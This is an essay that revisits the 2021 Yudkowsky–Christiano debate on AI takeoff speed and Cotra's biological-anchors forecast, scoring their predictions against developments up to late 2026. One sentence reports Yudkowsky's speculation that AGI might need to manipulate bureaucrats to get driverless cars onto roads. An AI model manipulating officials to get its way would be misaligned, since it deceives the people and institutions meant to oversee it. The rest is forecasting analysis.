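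AlphaFold 2 had surprised researchers who work on protein structure. Christiano counted it as evidence against his view, though not strong evidence, and guessed that DeepMind had used many more people than its rivals. Yudkowsky also guessed that it had, with perhaps 20 deep-learning researchers against one to three in earlier efforts. But he didn't think the smaller groups could have come close to DeepMind's results even with its computing power, because they wouldn't have thought of its methods.

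On 3 November Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new system that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. He said that if the result was real, it was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to current AI. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen estimated that an efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not shocking. He also thought few people had worked seriously on the problem, and that combining two existing methods would have beaten the record.

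Yudkowsky asked whether this meant that AGI had to come from mainstream AI research rather than a neglected corner like this one. Christiano agreed that his view depended on something like that. He expected the research leading to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. Yudkowsky thought this assumed a world without secrets, in which nobody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

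That assumption explains their readings of all three AI systems. Christiano can attribute each surprise to a field having few researchers, which is a fair defence as long as he accepts that big surprises in crowded fields would count against him. He did accept this, saying it would be a significant strike against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, at machine translation the next year by a factor of ten in computing power.

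### Trend lines and regulation

Shulman thought useful ideas are spread out enough that the work of thousands of people averages into fairly steady progress. He expected AI to speed up AI research wildly near the end, but he thought it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for a secret algorithm with no slightly worse predecessors to arrive at exactly that moment.

Some of the evidence for steady progress came from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace's team had searched 38 historical trends, in things like ship size and bridge length, and found ten events that caused large, robust jumps. The team had picked trends likely to contain jumps, so the result is not an estimate of how common jumps are. Yudkowsky did not see what bridges had to do with AGI. Cotra explained that the survey was about how often someone finds a huge improvement in something many people are already trying hard to improve.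 The Wright brothers made a jump in flight, which few people were working on, but not in the cost of travel. Yudkowsky replied that nobody at the time could have predicted their aeroplane by studying the travel industry.

They also disagreed about whether useful AI would show up in world output at all. Yudkowsky said people could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait years for permission to sell it. He said better AI would run into the same obstacles in housing, medicine and transport. Christiano thought these were the wrong industries to watch, because explosive growth would start with factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips. Cotra added that Google already used machine learning to manage its own chips, and that no regulator had stopped it. Shulman went through the economy sector by sector and found many places where regulation would not seriously block AI.

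Yudkowsky conceded that if AI removed the bottlenecks in chipmaking and chip output quadrupled, that would feel like part of a "foom story" even if world output barely grew. The concession was sensible, since a country can forbid AI-built houses without slowing down AI research.

### The two views in late 2026

Some developments would fit both views, such as ordinary economic growth and benchmarks that follow their existing trends. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end, while Christiano expected it until AI became much more powerful. In September 2021 they looked for observations that would favour one side.

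| Observation | Whose view it favours |
|---|---|
| Spending on a single AGI project passes $50 billion | Christiano's, slightly |
| That spending reaches $10 trillion | Christiano's, by perhaps 20 to 1 |
| A company prepares to build a factory that can copy itself, including its chips and solar panels | Christiano's |
| AI can fully replace programmers, but investment in improving it stays small | Yudkowsky's |
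| AI looks very capable but adds little economic value | Yudkowsky's |
| Scaling up existing designs stops working, then one clever idea makes a dramatic difference | Yudkowsky's |

World output was still growing at roughly 3% a year in the mid-2020s, with no sign of a jump to 19%. Meanwhile, as djbinder reported, Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal Claude models. Yudkowsky had suggested that such a proof, if it came before any big AI-driven growth, would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano had given about a one-in-three chance that a proof would come before sustained growth of 7% a year, and later said it wouldn't surprise him much. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because AI has become very capable at some things without visibly changing world economic growth.

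Investment favours Christiano's view. He described trillions of dollars going into AI, with revenues probably in the trillions too, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Spending has not clearly reached that level, but *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in the year. That is far more than the $10 billion Christiano estimated for AI research in 2021, though the two figures don't measure the same thing.

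Yudkowsky had thought investment would grow rapidly mainly if AI began making huge profits that regulators couldn't block. Instead, investors paid in advance. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Christiano had said the money would come largely in hopes of future profit. He was also right about input prices. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that AI was using about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, and that the market researcher IDC expected average smartphone prices to rise by about 29% in the year.

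The automation of AI research also looks gradual so far. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. These agents were developed from the language models that attract most of the industry's money, so the leading approach is still the mainstream one, as Christiano's argument requires.

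Completing half of such tasks does not double the speed of research, however, because Christiano was measuring the progress of the whole field, including its bottlenecks. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published by The News International in November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

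Yudkowsky's view allows for a period like this, since he had imagined up to two years of half-genius systems before the end. But Christiano predicted it more definitely. Each year that AI does a growing share of the research without a sudden jump makes Christiano's account more likely.

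## Can AI progress be forecast, and how did the forecasts turn out?

Someone can be right that AI progress will be gradual and still be wrong by decades about when it will reach a given point. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For the next few years, her report on biological anchors was the landmark forecast. In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a long fictional dialogue attacking it.

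### Cotra's method

Cotra compared the computing needed to train such an AI with the amount somebody could afford in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which somebody could afford enough. She measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP.

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative AI would need, so Cotra based her estimates on biology, as Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Cotra took a figure near the middle, 10¹⁵, and multiplied it by ten because she assumed engineers would do somewhat worse than nature. A neural network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with GPT-3's 10¹¹. The computation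 needed to train it then depends on how long the AI has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did.

| Anchor | FLOP needed for training | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
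| Brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights Alexander lists add up to 90%. The childhood figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second times the roughly billion seconds it takes to grow up. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time that animals with neurons have existed (10¹⁶ seconds) by the number alive at any moment (10²⁰) and the computing each one does (10⁵ FLOP per second). This treats every animal as a nematode worm, because nematodes are so numerous that other animals barely change the total.

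In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Over twenty years, eight halvings of each would cut the cost by a factor of about 65,000 (256 × 256), to roughly $150 billion. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, passing $100 billion by 2040. With these round numbers, the 10³³ anchor implies a date of about 2040. Cotra's full calculation combined all the anchors, with wide uncertainty around each, and gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

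Alexander changed several inputs to values he found more plausible, and the median moved only to about 2065. This stability made him a little nervous. The anchors differed by seventeen orders of magnitude, yet four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, the same date that expert surveys and a public forecasting site had given.

### Yudkowsky's objection

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec and his book *Mind Children*. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec expects strong AI by about 2010, because supercomputers will match the brain's 10 trillion operations per second by then. The hardware arrived in 2008, but strong AI didn't come with it. Some readers objected that the real Moravec never gave this date, pointing out that the relevant section of the book is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028.

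The argument doesn't depend on Moravec, though. Yudkowsky said that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing AGI requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing, but they know almost nothing about the other two. The brain shows how much computing evolution's design uses, but engineers will use a different design. He compared this to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once people can supply a computer with 20 watts.

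Alexander illustrated the same worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel in space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist measures it, plots the growing size of ships, and predicts that spaceflight will begin in the year a ship is as big as the Moon.

Yudkowsky also argued that new methods keep changing how much computing is needed. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution to produce a mind. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and this had cut the computing needed by around ten orders of magnitude. He expected more such changes, and didn't think a steady halving every two or three years could represent them. Applied to the past, he said, that rate implied that people with the methods of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program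 with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing, even though researchers in 2006 could barely train a network more than a few layers deep.

Yudkowsky also complained that Cotra's dates were too late. The fictional Open Philanthropy asks how an estimate can be both uninformative and predictably too late. Yudkowsky's character admits that "there's some justice to that" and restates the objection as two claims, that the method gives very little information about the date and that his own model happens to give an earlier one. He expected an earlier date because researchers look for the easiest route and would have three decades to find it. If AGI came around 2025, existing methods must have been enough, and if it came in 2040, it would be by a route that Cotra didn't know about.

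In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also makes fun of the 2050 estimate, which came from a 2020 report. According to a joke known as Platt's law, every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. He makes fun of his own forecasts too. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate, and he once spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt.

Yudkowsky's energy comparison proves less than he wanted. By 2020 there was good evidence that more computing made neural networks better, while nobody expected more energy alone to make a program more intelligent. That is a reason to take a brain-based estimate of computing more seriously than a brain-based estimate of energy.

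### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that Cotra had never assumed AGI would come from the methods of 2020. He read her report as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI would arrive, because by the time somebody can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or more cheaply. Cotra herself had written that her model's chances of transformative AI were probably too high for years as early as 2025, when data and testing might delay it, and too low for years like 2075, by which time people would probably have found another path.

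Karnofsky found only one passage in which Yudkowsky addressed the upper bound. In it, Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force route would work at all, because he thought a scaled-up GPT would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender.

Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010–2020. He thought that if AGI arrived around 2060, his own median, the forecast would still be impressively close for a technology nobody knew how to build. It would look even better if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect. In response to Platt's law, Karnofsky said that his median was forty years away, not thirty, and that he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within fifteen.

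This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra ignored new methods. But an upper bound is a weaker claim than most readers took from the report, and Cotra had called her probabilities "a rough central estimate". An upper bound of 2052 is also little help to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030.

### What went wrong with the estimate

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thought the report had got most of the difficult things right. In his view, AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and Cotra had been nearly right about the growth in spending and the fall in prices. But he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. He said Cotra had already moved her own date to 2040 by 2022, and he guessed that it was even earlier by the time he wrote.

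He attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. He took these numbers from John Crox, who in 2025 had checked a later version of the model by Tom Davidson against data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had expected the effective computing power behind the best models to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Getting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³³ takes 18 years at the expected rate and less than ten at the actual one. With the new figures, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

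Cotra had relied mostly on one paper, by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a transformative task to be harder than progress on a simple benchmark. Later research showed that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet found the easy savings. Her adjustment explains only part of the error, since even halving every 16 months is an efficiency gain of only about 70% a year. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

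Other critics had nearly identified the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the model was overconfident because it treated such rates as fixed numbers. The strange anchors attracted most of the ridicule, but Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor would barely have changed the result.

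Alexander gave Yudkowsky credit for expecting AGI before 2050, since he had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would invent a better method first. But no new method on the scale Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind had appeared, and Alexander thought progress had been smooth and measurable, as Cotra had expected.

Yudkowsky deserves slightly more credit than that, because he did question the number that turned out to be wrong. When the fictional Open Philanthropy mentions the halving every two to three years, his character jokes that he had been wondering which adjustable number let the model land on exactly thirty years. But correcting one or two inputs apparently turns the method into a reasonable forecast, which should not happen if the method "never works". The corrected date of 2030 is still only a forecast, and its main support so far is that it agrees with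 what many people in the field already believe.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent a lot of time looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several things he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect many $10 million programmers either. He was happy to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the world was about to end.

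In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students, as the subject of their bet. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the same time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, in any of those years.

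In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their experimental language models had each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the threshold for gold. Both solved the first five problems and neither solved the sixth. The contest's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's. Christiano had already written, on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

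An AI won gold, which Yudkowsky had given a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. That is one bit of evidence, since a bit is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 to 1, which is 0.13 bits. Yudkowsky stood to gain much more because both thought gold unlikely and he gave it the higher probability. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which didn't happen, but Yudkowsky gave no number for it, so their forecasts on that question can't be compared.

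A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have published his own verdict.

One bit is a small amount of evidence. Christiano had warned that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question, and that the result would be little evidence about smooth progress in crowded fields, because few people had been working on theorem proving. But he also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, roughly doubling the odds of each.

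His reason for the takeoff update was that a gold would suggest progress depended more on engineering effort than on the steady scaling of machine learning. That reason looks less convincing now, because the winners were general language models from two of the biggest laboratories, whereas Christiano had thought a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in an easy year. But Noam Brown of OpenAI said his company's result came from a small team pursuing an idea few people believed in, which is closer to the kind of surprise Yudkowsky expected.

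Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals showed little new ability. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five problems the models solved were rated 25 or lower, and the one they missed was rated 50. Google's systems had already solved a problem rated 30 in that year's US olympiad and one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems as easy as these. But the models' reliability impressed Epoch AI, because they had a single attempt and produced five proofs without a gap.

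Epoch AI is probably right that observers in July 2025 had little reason to be surprised, but the bet was about what people should have expected in 2021, when the best language models were far below this level. AI was partly lucky to win the medal, because the problems were easy. That luck matters less now, since AI proved famous open conjectures in 2026.

### Nvidia, search and self-driving cars

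Three other predictions from the 2021 debates are specific enough to check. Christiano expected Nvidia, which designs the chips that train most AI, to lose ground to other companies exposed to AI. Instead, in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, roughly nine times its value in September 2021. This was a clear miss, although the prediction was more about which company would profit from AI than about how suddenly AI would advance.

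Yudkowsky said that stacking more layers would not be enough to reach AGI, and that GPT-3 had no setting for deeper search. A Go program can look further ahead if it gets more time, whereas GPT-3 spent about the same amount of computation on every word it produced. Developers have since built reasoning models, which have something like this setting. They write out long chains of working before they answer, and they do better on hard problems with more time. Brown said that OpenAI's first such model, o1, thought for seconds and the Olympiad model for hours.

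This was a good prediction, and probably Yudkowsky's most useful one about the technology, because he named a specific thing that language models lacked and it mattered a lot. It doesn't show that his wider expectations were right. In the dialogue he guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would behave like an imagined GPT-4 "but not much better". Nobody has tested this, since developers changed the training as they scaled up the models. But the reasoning models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and Alexander did not think the change was a new paradigm.

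Yudkowsky also said that the world might end before self-driving cars reached the mass market. He had told Christiano on 14 September that AGI technology would probably be good enough to drive, but that it couldn't get the cars onto the roads unless it could also manipulate bureaucrats. Waymo now runs paid driverless taxis in several US cities. Most people still can't buy or hail a driverless car, so the prediction could still come true, but regulators have been much more willing to allow them than Yudkowsky expected.
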